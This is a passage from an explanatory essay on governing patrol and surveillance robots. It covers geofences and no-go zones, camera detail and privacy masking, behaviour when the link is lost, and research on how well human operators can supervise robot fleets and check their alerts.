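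None of these places is closed to the cameras, and the limit applies to analysis of the images. The police officer who authorises a deployment must weigh the sensitivity of these places, consider whether something less intrusive would work, and refuse if the deployment would be disproportionate. The clinic beside the car park would therefore count more strongly against scanning there than an office would, but the officer could still approve it if they thought the case was strong enough.

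A fixed ban would better protect patients from an officer who overestimates the need to scan. It would also stop police from looking for a confused patient who had wandered out of the clinic, even though the Met permits scanning to find missing people. The town could instead ban scanning around the clinic by default and let someone outside the police lift the ban for a few hours to find a named person. Somewhat similarly, the AI Act requires a judge or independent authority to approve police use of live facial recognition. Seeking approval would take police time, so an emergency exception with review afterwards would probably be necessary.

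Protests need separate treatment because a march can make an ordinary shopping street sensitive, since the people on it are expressing political views. The Met's policy tells officers to consider whether scanning would discourage people from attending, including when a march only passes through a crime hotspot. The Equality and Human Rights Commission wants police to meet a higher standard of justification at protests. Holgate and Farbey said that the concern might be important but was not the question before them.

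Carlo told the court that she was active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at King Charles's coronation, but stayed away after the Met announced that it would use facial recognition there. Her decision shows how surveillance can deter someone before a camera has recorded her. It isn't good evidence of how most protesters would behave, because she is a committed campaigner against the technology.

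A rule about protests has to work at short notice for a patrol robot, because a geofence drawn in January won't include a vigil organised in March. Someone has to be responsible for checking what is happening along the route and for moving the robot or switching off its recording. Leaving this to crowd-detection software would be risky, because the robot would have to observe the protest to recognise it.

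### Publishing patrols in advance

The Policing Project wants police to announce in advance where surveillance robots will patrol and why. It worries that police might otherwise send robots to some neighbourhoods and human officers to others, and that a robot outside a mosque or at a march might deter people from going. Police could keep a location secret if they documented significant reasons for doing so.

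Disclosure lets residents object before a patrol begins and compare the stated reason with the places that police chose. If a department gave "vehicle theft" as its reason for patrolling outside a place of worship, residents could ask for the theft figures. Isaacs and colleagues report that many American agencies won't reveal even the general locations of their surveillance technology, so disclosure would be a considerable change. It doesn't, however, bar a robot from entering, viewing, recording or analysing anything.

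The exception is loose because the agency that wants secrecy also records the reasons for it. Outside audits could catch abuse, but only after the patrol. The Met's policy on facial recognition has narrower exceptions. Officers should normally announce a deployment in advance, and may skip the notice only if the use is urgent, or if it is based on specific intelligence and notice could expose the source or defeat the purpose. A patrol robot would rarely meet either condition, since its patrols are planned and visible. Police could also publish any secret location once the reason for secrecy had passed.

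One objection is that announcements help criminals avoid the robot. This matters if the patrol is meant to catch people, but much less if it is meant to deter them, and deterrence is the usual argument for patrol robots. A burglar who reads the schedule and avoids the car park has been deterred from stealing there, though he may go somewhere else.

Notice can also be too vague to be useful. Carlo complained that the Met's social media posts did not make clear where the cameras would stand. The judges excluded this evidence because it concerned how the Met applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. For a robot, a useful notice would have to give the route, the hours and the sensors in use. A patient could then choose an appointment outside those hours, if the clinic had one. But she should not have to plan her medical care around a robot, so notice is a poor substitute for keeping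 the number-plate reader switched off near the clinic.

The announcement itself kept Carlo away from the coronation, so announcing a robot patrol at a protest could cause some of the harm that the Policing Project wants to prevent. But secrecy would be worse, because protesters who suspected surveillance anywhere could not find out where there was none. If police have no good reason to send a robot to a protest, they can avoid both problems by announcing that it won't be there.

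### Streets, private land and limits by purpose

Property law limits where a robot may go, even though it doesn't mention surveillance. The Met conceded in court that it had no legal authority to put its cameras in back gardens or on business premises. An owner can lift this limit by giving permission. The same law generally lets owners use robots on their own land, so a company that owns a car park can let a robot drive around it all night.

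A property owner can give a robot permission to patrol only the owner's own land. In 2017 an animal shelter in San Francisco became involved in a dispute over a patrol robot's presence on the pavement. A robot that guards a building from outside often needs to use the pavement, but so do people who have no connection with the building and never agreed to its security arrangements. They can avoid a private car park more easily than the only pavement along a street.

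Property boundaries give little protection from cameras. If a city ordered a robot off the pavement, its owner could move it two metres back onto private land and film the same people walking past. The order would free the space for pedestrians and wheelchair users without making much difference to their privacy. To protect both access and privacy, the city would need separate rules on using the pavement and on recording people there.

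Some limits depend on purpose rather than location, including Canada's official "no-go zones" for data practices. The Policing Project has a similar rule for police robots, under which police could use data collected for an authorised purpose only for that purpose or another that the regulation authorised. If the town authorised the number-plate reader only to find stolen cars, nobody could later search its records to learn who visits the clinic, wherever the robot had read the plates.

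A limit by purpose still applies to the data after the robot has left, unlike a geofence. It is harder to enforce because the same search of the same records might serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one, and the software can't tell which the user has in mind. The town could require a written reason for every search and audit a sample of them. It could also delete the plate of every car that isn't on the stolen list as soon as the reader has checked it, so that nobody could later search those records for a forbidden purpose. Facial recognition systems in England similarly delete the faces that don't match.

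### Where crime is reported

High crime is the most obvious reason to send a robot somewhere, but police already patrol many high-crime places heavily, and residents would also bear most of the robot's surveillance. Isaacs and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and equity. They give the example of New York, where police drew public criticism for early uses of a robot dog in both a Bronx neighbourhood and a Manhattan housing project.

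The Met settles part of this trade-off through a technical choice, ranking each hexagon within its local command area. Every part of London therefore has hotspots, including the quiet parts. Suppose one command area has 100 hexagons with about 200 crimes a year each, and another has 100 hexagons with about 20 each. Ranking the areas separately by crime rate produces 25 hotspots in each, whereas ranking them together would put all 50 in the first. The local ranking spreads the burden more evenly, but it makes some fairly safe streets eligible while leaving out more dangerous ones elsewhere.

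Eligibility doesn't determine where the cameras go, however, because a central group at the Met considers bids for them and could accept mostly those from the same few districts. Thompson told the court he was concerned that cameras often go to places with larger Black communities. Holgate and Farbey agreed that a discriminatory effect could make the policy unlawful, but they said the claimants had barely argued the point. Testing for such an effect would require comparing where the Met has sent the cameras with who lives there and how much crime they face.

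The choice of crime data also matters, given Asaro's warning that records from past patrols can be used to justify new ones. Victims' reports depend less on where police patrol than arrests do, because a shopkeeper reports a burglary whether or not police were nearby. But people who distrust the police report less, so these reports aren't neutral either.

Residents of a high-crime street may want more patrols but object to being watched. Isaacs and colleagues would leave the decision to elected lawmakers, perhaps locally, with state laws that at least make police disclose where they use the technology. Local politicians know the area and answer to its voters, although a majority could still vote to put the robots in other people's neighbourhoods. A council could reduce that risk by capping the hours a robot spends in any one district and making police justify each renewal with evidence that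 crime there has fallen.

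## Engineering tests of geofences, viewing limits and remote takeover

A town's contract can bar a patrol robot from the clinic's ramp, but the robot will stay off only if someone converts that rule into data its navigation software can use. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, is a useful example because its developers publish instructions for each step.

### From a painted map to a robot that stops

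According to Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, staff copy the robot's map, which is a picture of the site from above, and paint the forbidden areas black in an ordinary image editor. The software divides this copy, called the mask, into cells and gives each a value from 0 to 100. The robot may drive through a cell at 0 and may never enter one at 100. Values in between discourage entry but don't forbid it. For a robot that must stay in marked lanes, staff leave the lanes free and forbid everything else.

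Nav2 applies these values to two maps, one for planning the route and one for steering through the robot's immediate surroundings. The route planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost. If staff put the ban only on the route map, the planner draws routes around the zone, but a robot that swerves to avoid a shopping trolley may still cross its edge. If they put it only on the steering map, the robot won't enter the zone, but its planned route may run through it and leave the robot stuck at the edge. Nav2's documentation therefore recommends putting the ban on both maps.

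Small mistakes in the settings can undo all this. By default, the software recognises only free, banned and unknown cells, so an employee who paints the area outside the clinic grey to discourage the robot may only have marked it as unknown. Another setting swaps black and white, and the wrong value would open the ramp to the robot and close the rest of the car park. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* warns that some planners keep only the robot's centre out of a zone unless staff add a buffer around the zone, so half the robot could end up on the ramp. If the robot is already inside a zone, perhaps because someone pushed it there, staff can turn on a setting that replaces the ban with a very large route-planning penalty so that the robot can drive out.

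The mask affects only the routes the software plans. An operator who takes over with a joystick could drive up the ramp unless the tele-operation software checks the mask too.

Because the planner can also fail, a careful design includes a separate check that can stop the robot. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes one for obstacles, which reads the laser scanner and other sensors directly, bypasses the maps and the planner, and slows or stops the robot when something gets too close. It would stop the robot in front of a wall, but not at the edge of a zone marked only in black on a mask. It is also not certified as industrial safety equipment.

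*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a boundary-checking device that NASA engineers built for drones. The device works independently of the autopilot and has a second source of position besides GPS. Without that second source, one bad GPS signal could mislead both systems. The device calculates how far the drone would travel if its motors stopped, then draws a line at that distance from the no-fly zone and a warning line further out. Both lines move outwards as the drone speeds up. At the warning line, the device signals the autopilot to turn away. If the drone crosses the inner line, the device forces it to land or cuts the power.

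In one series of test flights, Young and colleagues flew a drone across a boundary many times with their device limited to giving signals. They found no false alarms and no missed crossings. In another test, they deliberately planned a route into a no-fly zone at 8 metres a second. The drone turned back at the warning line three times, flying slower and getting closer to the zone on the later attempts. They then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, and the device made the drone land before it reached the zone. They were testing their own device and give results for only two scenarios, so the flights don't establish how often it would fail over years of service. But the results are good evidence for keeping the boundary check separate from the software that drives the robot.

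### How wide the margin has to be

A robot has to start stopping before it reaches the edge of a zone. It may be closer to the edge than its software calculates, and it keeps moving while it reacts and brakes. The safety margin is therefore:

position error + (speed × delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A robot moving at three miles per hour, or 1.34 metres a second, travels about 2.7 metres during a two-second delay from the data link and the operator. Braking fairly gently, at 1 metre per second squared, adds another 0.9 metres.

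Position error depends heavily on the surroundings. *Positional Accuracy of Portable GPS Devices during Different Ride Conditions* (2022) reports an average error of 6.68 feet (about 2 metres) for five GPS units carried on an electric scooter under clear rural skies. Errors are larger in cities because signals bounce between tall buildings. The City of Stockholm's *Data driven regulation of Micromobility* (2022), which reports a year-long trial with rental scooter companies, gives typical errors of 5 to 10 metres and a maximum of 20. The European Space Agency (ESA) puts the error around some city geofences in the tens of metres.

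| Situation | Position error | Distance during delay | Braking | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open sky, robot stops itself after 0.1 seconds | 2 m | 0.1 m | 0.9 m | 3.0 m |
| Open sky, operator stops it after 2 seconds | 2 m | 2.7 m | 0.9 m | 5.6 m |
| City street, operator stops it | 10 m | 2.7 m | 0.9 m | 13.6 m |
| City street, largest error in Stockholm | 20 m | 2.7 m | 0.9 m | 23.6 m |

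The open-sky rows use an average error, so a real margin would have to be wider to cover times when the error is larger. A margin of 13.6 metres would close the lane beside the clinic and perhaps half of a small car park. GPS alone is therefore too inaccurate to keep a robot off one particular ramp. A robot that compares its lidar readings with a stored map can usually locate itself much more precisely. This would also help in multi-storey car parks, where Stockholm found it hard to tell levels apart by GPS.

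The table also shows that the robot should enforce the boundary itself, because waiting for an operator would add about 2.5 metres to its stopping distance. But faster braking can't correct a position error. In the simulations in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026), drones stopped at the boundary without overshooting it, whatever their starting speed, because the control formula sets the speed to zero there. A real drone with a ten-metre position error could follow the formula exactly and still stop ten metres inside the zone.

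### What a camera can see from a permitted lane

A perfect geofence would still let the camera look across the line. The detail in a picture depends on how many pixels cover each metre of the scene:

pixels per metre = image width in pixels ÷ (2 × distance × tangent of half the viewing angle)

Suppose the car-park robot's camera records images 3,840 pixels wide and the robot stands 30 metres from a lit kitchen window. With a 60-degree view, the picture covers a width of about 34.6 metres, at 111 pixels per metre. Zooming in to 15 degrees narrows this to 7.9 metres, at 486 pixels per metre. A face about 16 centimetres wide grows from 18 pixels across to 78, although the robot hasn't moved.

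The current international standard, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), defines seven levels of detail. The wide view falls between "discern" (80 pixels per metre) and "perceive" (125), which both concern objects and their movements. With it, an operator could see that someone is in the kitchen. The zoomed view is far above "characterise" (250), at which a viewer can make out the type of person, their gait and what they are doing. It falls just short of "validate" (500), which the robot would reach by rolling less than a metre closer. According to Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), written by the standard's project lead, "validate" gives enough detail for a viewer to recognise a known person and for most facial recognition software to work.

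Under the 2014 edition of the standard, 250 pixels per metre was enough to identify someone "beyond reasonable doubt", so the zoomed view would have passed easily. The new edition drops that level because forensic experts consider such certainty impossible. Its highest level, 1,500 pixels per metre, matches the quality of a passport photo.

Darkness, blur and reflections on the glass would make the actual camera image worse than these figures suggest. But the operator may not need a clear view of a face to identify someone, because the address already narrows the possibilities to the people who live there.

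The town could try to protect the kitchen by enlarging the no-go zone. To keep the zoomed view below 125 pixels per metre, the robot would have to stay about 117 metres from the window, which would probably exclude it from the whole car park.

### Zoom locks, masks and routes out of sight

A zoom lock closes off less space. At 30 metres, keeping the view wider than about 54 degrees limits detail to less than 125 pixels per metre. But the lock must also account for distance, because at 10 metres even a 60-degree view gives 333 pixels per metre. Near the building, the camera would have to turn away or the software would have to hide the windows.

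Masking hides part of a picture, such as a resident's window. An installer can set the mask once on a fixed camera, but a moving robot's software has to recalculate the window's place in every frame, so errors in the robot's position and direction shift the mask. At 30 metres, a one-degree error in direction shifts it by about half a metre, and a two-metre position error can shift it by another two. To allow for both, the mask would need to extend about 2.5 metres beyond the window on each side, which would also hide much of the wall. Masking protects the resident much better if the robot applies it before storing or sending the video, because masking only the operator's screen leaves the company with a recording of the room behind the window.

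The robot can also stop using a sensor in certain places. Steve's *[Nav2] New Binary Costmap Filter*, a developer's post on the project's forum, introduces a filter that uses a painted map to switch functions on and off. In a demonstration on a hospital map, the robot stops passing on camera images when it enters a marked area and resumes when it leaves. Because the filter depends on the robot's position rather than the camera's view, a robot in the corridor could film the inside of a bathroom through an open door, even if the whole bathroom were marked. To prevent this, staff would have to mark every spot from which the camera can see in. The method suits a number-plate reader better, because the reader has a short range and the robot can drive without it.

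Ideally, software would determine what the camera can see and plan a route accordingly. *Privadome* (2022), which describes a system for protecting people from the cameras of delivery drones, includes a test of the first step. The researchers ran 20 trials with a person at a known location, ten inside the camera's view and ten outside. The software classified 19 correctly. In the other trial, it classified a person near the edge of the picture as out of view. The researchers attributed the error to the GPS readings. When they simulated the experiment with coordinates from Google Maps, the software made no mistakes.

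The mistake was the kind that harms privacy, and with only ten trials inside the view, the true rate of such misses could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The researchers also got the person's position from a phone. Pedestrians who wanted to avoid a robot's camera might therefore have to share their location with the system, and few of them would consider that better for their privacy. The approach would work better for the flats than for people walking past, because windows don't move.

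For the second step, staff could give a higher weight to every cell from which the camera can see a window. Suppose the robot can go 40 metres past the flats, in full view of the windows, or 70 metres around the back. The planner will choose the back route if a metre in view of the windows counts as more than 1.75 ordinary metres. Someone has to choose that number, which determines how much farther the robot will drive to protect the residents' privacy. But a robot that never sees the front of the flats can't report a burglar climbing in there.

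### When the robot should call someone

A protest that forms during a patrol won't be on the no-go mask, but adding a zone for it is technically easy. *Nav2 virtual layer plugin* describes an add-on that lets staff draw or remove forbidden shapes while the robot is driving. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) reports calculating new drone geofences in roughly 0.7 to 3.4 seconds, depending on the method and system. A patrol robot would travel at most 4.6 metres in that time.

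The robot could detect a protest without filming it by using its lidar, which doesn't photograph faces. If the lidar detected more than fifteen people ahead, the robot could stop recording, keep its distance and call the operator. It would also do this for people leaving a concert, but that mistake would interrupt the patrol for only a few minutes.

A map also can't encode limits on how a robot moves around a particular person. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, imagine a robot following someone who is walking home alone at night. The robot keeps a constant, safe distance, which is acceptable by the usual measures of navigation, but the person could reasonably fear an attack. American law generally allows self-defence against a reasonably perceived threat of imminent physical harm, even if the threat isn't real. Because a robot is property,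 the person might be justified in destroying it. The paper doesn't test how people react, but its example shows a gap in planning software that treats people only as obstacles. A patrol robot could avoid the problem without an operator by never staying behind the same person for more than, say, twenty seconds.

Each call takes some of the operator's attention, so a robot should call only when human judgement could change what happens next. For the car-park robot, reasonable triggers would include:

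- someone is lying on the ground, asks for help or asks to speak to a human
- the robot would have to approach a person, or can't leave them a clear way out
- a crowd has formed on the route
- the robot has turned back twice from the edge of the same no-go zone
- its position has become too uncertain for the safety margin.

The robot should already be doing something safe when it calls the operator, such as waiting at a distance with its camera at the widest setting, because the operator may be busy with another site.

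The robot's own collision check should also stay on after the operator takes over. If the robot and a pedestrian move towards each other at 1.34 metres a second each, the gap between them shrinks by 5.4 metres during a two-second delay. The operator might then steer around someone who is no longer where the screen shows them.

### When the link drops

If the data link fails, nobody can take over the robot, and simply stopping can cause harm. A robot that stops on the clinic's ramp blocks wheelchair users, and one that stops in a narrow lane could hold up an ambulance. If it stops between two parked vans, it might trap the person it was sent to check on.

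Sudden stopping can be dangerous as well. On one pedestrian street in Stockholm, scooter companies used a geofence to limit speeds to 6 kilometres an hour. Riders coming out of side streets at normal speed slowed abruptly at the boundary, which caused some incidents, so the city had the limit removed around the crossings. The City of Stockholm recommends that companies make scooters slow down more smoothly. Patrol robots move more slowly and have no rider to throw off, but a cyclist close behind could still run into one that stops suddenly.

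Many drones fly back to their starting point when they lose their link. A patrol robot could drive back too, as long as its route home avoids the same no-go zones as its patrol. But if it always did so, a thief could use a radio jammer to make it leave the car park before breaking into a car.

A fixed response will therefore be wrong in some places. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA drone system that chooses among several responses, depending on whether the drone has lost its link, position or control, or is too close to an obstacle. The system can carry out the response automatically or through a pilot, but only automatic responses help when the link is down.

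A ground robot can handle a lost link more easily than a drone because it can wait without using much power. It could slow down within a couple of seconds, move off any ramp, doorway or crossing, and drive to the nearest waiting place that staff had approved. There it could switch on a light and display a phone number. If it was already talking to someone, it should play a recorded message saying that the connection has failed and explaining how to get help.

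The company also has to decide which sensors stay on when the robot loses its link to the operator. Losing the link shouldn't give the robot more freedom to approach people, zoom in or start new recordings. The robot could keep the sensors it needs to move safely and switch off the number-plate reader until the link returns.

### Who enforces the boundary

All these limits depend on someone keeping them in force, as users of DJI drones discovered in January 2025. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, introduced its geofencing system in 2013. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI's drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter restricted airspace.

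On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its American no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", after similar changes in parts of Europe. The app still warns users about airports, power plants and wildfires but no longer stops them from flying there, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. In a statement quoted by Newsshooter, DJI said its geofencing system had always been "an educational – not an enforcement – tool". DJI (2025) explained that the original system had been voluntary, that regulations had since matured, and that the operator bears final responsibility. Authorities can now also identify drones in flight by a signal the drones broadcast, which makes it easier to catch offenders.

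*Geofencing to Accelerate Digital Transitions* distinguishes geofences that inform or warn a driver from those that restrict the vehicle. DJI moved from restricting drones to warning pilots, which left pilots responsible for staying out and the authorities responsible for punishing those who didn't. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questioned whether pilots would obey the rules, because an unauthorised DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft around the same time. A warning can't stop a pilot who ignores it, but one collision doesn't show whether the change made flying more dangerous.

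DJI could make this change because no American law required the geofence. A town that relies on a robot maker's default zones could lose them in a software update. Publishing the zones does not ensure that companies use them either. Stockholm gave scooter companies digital access to its zones, but some companies did not use it to update their systems, and someone usually had to transfer the rules by hand. The city also found the scooters' position data too inaccurate to use as the only evidence for fines.

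The town's contract should therefore state who may edit the mask, require a record of every change and forbid the company from changing a ban to a warning without the town's consent. The town should also test the boundary on site, because a log based on a wrong position will show the robot in the wrong place. After each software update, an inspector could send the robot to a point on the clinic's ramp, first by planned route and then by joystick, and measure where it stops.

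## Experiments on people who supervise robots and check their alerts

A robot that stops safely and calls for help still needs someone who can answer in time and judge what its camera shows. Most experiments on whether people can do what the EU's AI Act will require of overseers used simulated drones, CCTV footage or simple laboratory tasks. Their results therefore apply only roughly to an operator watching several car parks on a screen.

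### How many robots one person can supervise

Engineers estimate this from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The usual estimate is:

robots per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a patrol robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can supervise 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots. She spends a minute on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

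This works only if the robots call one at a time. If three call at once, the third waits two minutes, and so does anyone who has asked it for help. If the averages stay the same but calls come at random and vary in length, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about two minutes with ten robots, and almost four in five calls come while the operator is busy. She is still idle for about a sixth of her shift, so a manager who looked only at her idle time might give her an eleventh robot. The average wait falls to about a minute with seven robots and to half a minute with five.

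*Reverse to Advance* (2026) includes a similar warning. It estimates that ten robots handling small objects would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 31% of the time, but adds that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". It proposes pausing only the robot that is waiting for help. A patrol robot can usually be paused too, but a person lying next to it may not be able to wait for the operator.

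Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured what waiting does to the estimate. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions for two half-hour sessions. The researchers timed how long drones waited because the operator was busy with another drone, and how long they waited because she hadn't noticed a problem. They then added the waiting time to the formula:

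robots per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a two-minute wait, the patrol example drops from ten robots to four (9 ÷ 3 + 1). In the experiment, the estimates fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The 36% drop occurred even with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention.

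Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The simulation also compressed several hours of flying into each half-hour. A night patrol has long quiet stretches, so queues should be shorter, but Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom can also stop people from noticing problems.

Other estimates vary widely with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found little benefit beyond about eight simulated robots in a search task. *Plan or not* (2014) put the limit at 2.3 robots in a remote search-and-rescue task if the robot could plan for itself, and 1.7 if it couldn't. *FleetScape* (2026) timed pilots supervising inspection drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Around half of the interactions were five-second take-offs, and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds. These times imply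 a limit of roughly nine to twelve drones if none has to wait for the pilot's attention.

Part of the variation may come from operators' beliefs about their robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports an experiment in which the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could manage. It argues that neglect time combines how long the robot can cope alone with how long the operator thinks it can. If a robot can cope alone for nine minutes but its operator checks it every three, and each check takes one minute, she can handle only 3 ÷ 1 + 1 = 4 such robots. If she leaves it alone for fifteen minutes, it may be stuck on a kerb for the last six.

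One officer could in theory supervise the dozens of robots that some scholars expect. If thirty robots each need a minute of help in turn, each must manage alone for 29 minutes at a time, which is realistic for driving around a car park. But alerts about people aren't evenly spaced. On a mild evening, all thirty robots may send alerts at once because someone is standing still outside at every site.

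A company can reduce the load during such an evening by parking some of the robots. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found the task harder and became more emotionally aroused as the number of active robots increased. The researchers suggest that deactivating some robots could reduce both effects.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Some companies have people watch the video continuously, while others, like Viabot, rely on alerts. Mackworth showed in 1948 that the longer people watch for brief, rare targets, the fewer they detect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the research since then and explain that detections can fall because observers get worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they become more reluctant to report them. A reluctant operator might improve if her manager stopped criticising false alarms, but that wouldn't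 help an operator who has become worse at recognising targets.

*The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a review of twelve studies of jobs such as air traffic control and nuclear operations, found that performance got worse within 5 to 15 minutes, though most of that evidence comes from simulations. According to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, some researchers think performance declines because sustained attention uses up mental resources, while others think it declines because bored people let their minds wander. Frequent breaks would help in the first case, and more varied work might be better in the second.

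CCTV specialists did better than these results suggest. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, compared novices with generalist and specialist operators. Participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalists got worse over time, but specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. Their experience may have taught them what to look for, or the job may attract and keep people who are good at it. A patrol company that moves operators between unfamiliar sites should expect results closer to the generalists'.

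Even an alert operator can miss something in plain view. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) showed footage of an alley to 84 soldiers whose duties included monitoring CCTV and 87 civilians with no such experience. Participants had to describe anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague at the scene. In the footage, a group of people began to push each other, apparently dealt drugs and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. For some viewers she left a parcel on the ground, and for others she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder.

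Afterwards, 66% of viewers could not report her correctly. Of those who could have seen the parcel, 55% missed it, and the figure for the pirate was 79%. Even when the researchers counted any mention of a figure in the background as seeing her, 39% of all viewers still missed her. She wasn't hard to see, since all 20 people in a pilot test who were told to look for her saw her. The soldiers did no better than the civilians, and people who had watched for 43 minutes did no worse than those who had watched for two.

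This differs from what Donald and colleagues found, probably because the tasks were different. Their participants searched long footage for several kinds of behaviour, whereas Näsholm and colleagues tested whether people who were busy with one incident noticed another. Experience may teach operators where to look without helping them watch two things at once. The task Näsholm and colleagues used is closer to checking an alert, since an operator studying the person by the clinic wall could overlook someone collapsing in the next bay, even on the same screen.

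The viewers in the alley experiment watched one screen and had no other tasks. *See no evil*, a review of the demands on surveillance staff, lists information overload, distraction and long shifts as problems at work. Control room operators could therefore do worse than these viewers.

### Taking over from the software

People who have left a task to a machine often perform badly when they have to step in, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes it to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust. The same research team had found earlier that an operator performs better with control over both the overall goal and the individual robots. In the 2019 experiment, 14 pairs of people used both kinds of control to direct eight robots in a building task. The participants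 were involved throughout, so the experiment didn't test how someone recovers after half an hour of inactivity.

The time an operator takes to regain awareness of a robot's situation is hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell could record when an operator selected a drone, but not when she understood its situation, so their interaction times include this delay without separating it out. *FleetScape* allows five seconds for it, on top of about 33 seconds of manual control. A patrol robot at walking pace would travel 6.7 metres in those five seconds. The two-second delay in the previous section's safety margins was for an operator who was already following the robot.

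Unlike a car on a motorway, a patrol robot can stand still while the operator looks around. The company could measure how long she needs by staging handovers. A few seconds after she takes control, the screen would go blank and she would have to say where the nearest pedestrian was and which way the robot was facing. The software could then keep the robot stationary for at least as long as most operators need to answer correctly.

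### Nine true alerts and a hundred false ones

Alerts save the operator from having to watch continuously, but if emergencies are rare, most alerts will be false, as in the earlier example of car-park thieves. This is true even of a much better detector. Suppose 100,000 people pass a robot and 10 of them need help. A detector that catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would produce 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones.

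- People who need help and trigger an alert: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- People who don't need help but trigger an alert: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alerts are true, or about one in twelve. An operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 92% of the time but help nobody. She would also rarely learn of her mistakes, because a sick person she ignored may walk home or call a friend.

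The detector nevertheless makes the operator's job easier, because people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Näsholm and colleagues describe a simulated luggage-screening experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the patrol example, the detector raises the share of people who need help from one in 10,000 passers-by to one in twelve alerts. If an operator missed 16% of the true alerts, about 7.6 of the ten people who need help would still get it, which is probably more than she would find by watching all 100,000 passers-by.

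Whether the supervisor can check each alert properly depends on how many sites she covers. At 40 seconds each, 109 alerts take about 73 minutes, which is little work for one site over a month. Fifty such sites would take about 60 hours a month, and several alerts would often arrive at once. At three seconds per alert, all fifty sites would take less than five hours a month.

Network-security analysts face similar conditions. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, they have to investigate many alerts one by one, and most are false. A patrol company could already use staged alerts to test whether operators have enough time, and these would also help when most alerts are false. Twenty staged emergencies would raise the share of alerts that deserve a response from 8% to 22%, and would show managers which operators had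 stopped looking. Operators must not be able to tell staged alerts from real ones, or they could learn to pass the test while ignoring real emergencies.

None of this helps the tenth person, whom the detector missed. No reviewer will see that person unless someone also checks a sample of the video that raised no alert.

### The operator's share of a decision

An operator can have the final say over every alert and still change almost nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much she contributes. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. For an action X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is:

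H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If X is the person's action and Y is the system's classification, the person's share of causal responsibility is:

human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the person's action once someone knows the system's recommendation. If the recommendation always determines her action, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If it makes no difference to what she does, her share is 1, or 100%.

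Suppose the software recommends sending a guard in half of all cases, and the operator follows each kind of recommendation 90% of the time. She then sends a guard in half of the cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, she has a 10% chance of doing the opposite, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and makes her share 47%. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%, because the formula measures her influence on the decision without measuring whether she judges well.

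In the example with 100,000 passers-by, suppose an operator sends help to all nine people who need it and to ten others. She has rejected 90 of the 100 false alerts, but her share is only about 28% because the detector had already ruled out 99,891 people she never saw. If she confirmed all 109 alerts, her share would be 0.

Douer and Meyer calculate that the share of a rational person who knows how accurate the machine is falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other things. They conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. The person's share rises again if she and the designers weigh mistakes very differently. For example, an operator who hates disturbing patients would rely less on software tuned to catch every possible thief, even if it were better than she is at detecting thieves.

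The model does not include time, so an operator who must approve each action can get the same score as one who can veto it. But a veto is of little use to an operator who is busy with another site when the robot acts. The model also holds the person and the system constant, although a patrol operator may get faster and less careful over the years. A company could recalculate the operator's share every month to detect this.

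### Too little trust as well as too much

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. Participants acted as quality inspectors and decided whether a rectangle came from a group of mostly short, intact items or mostly long, defective ones. A red or green light showed the system's classification. Each student did 100 trials with each of two systems, won or lost points, and then rated their own contribution.

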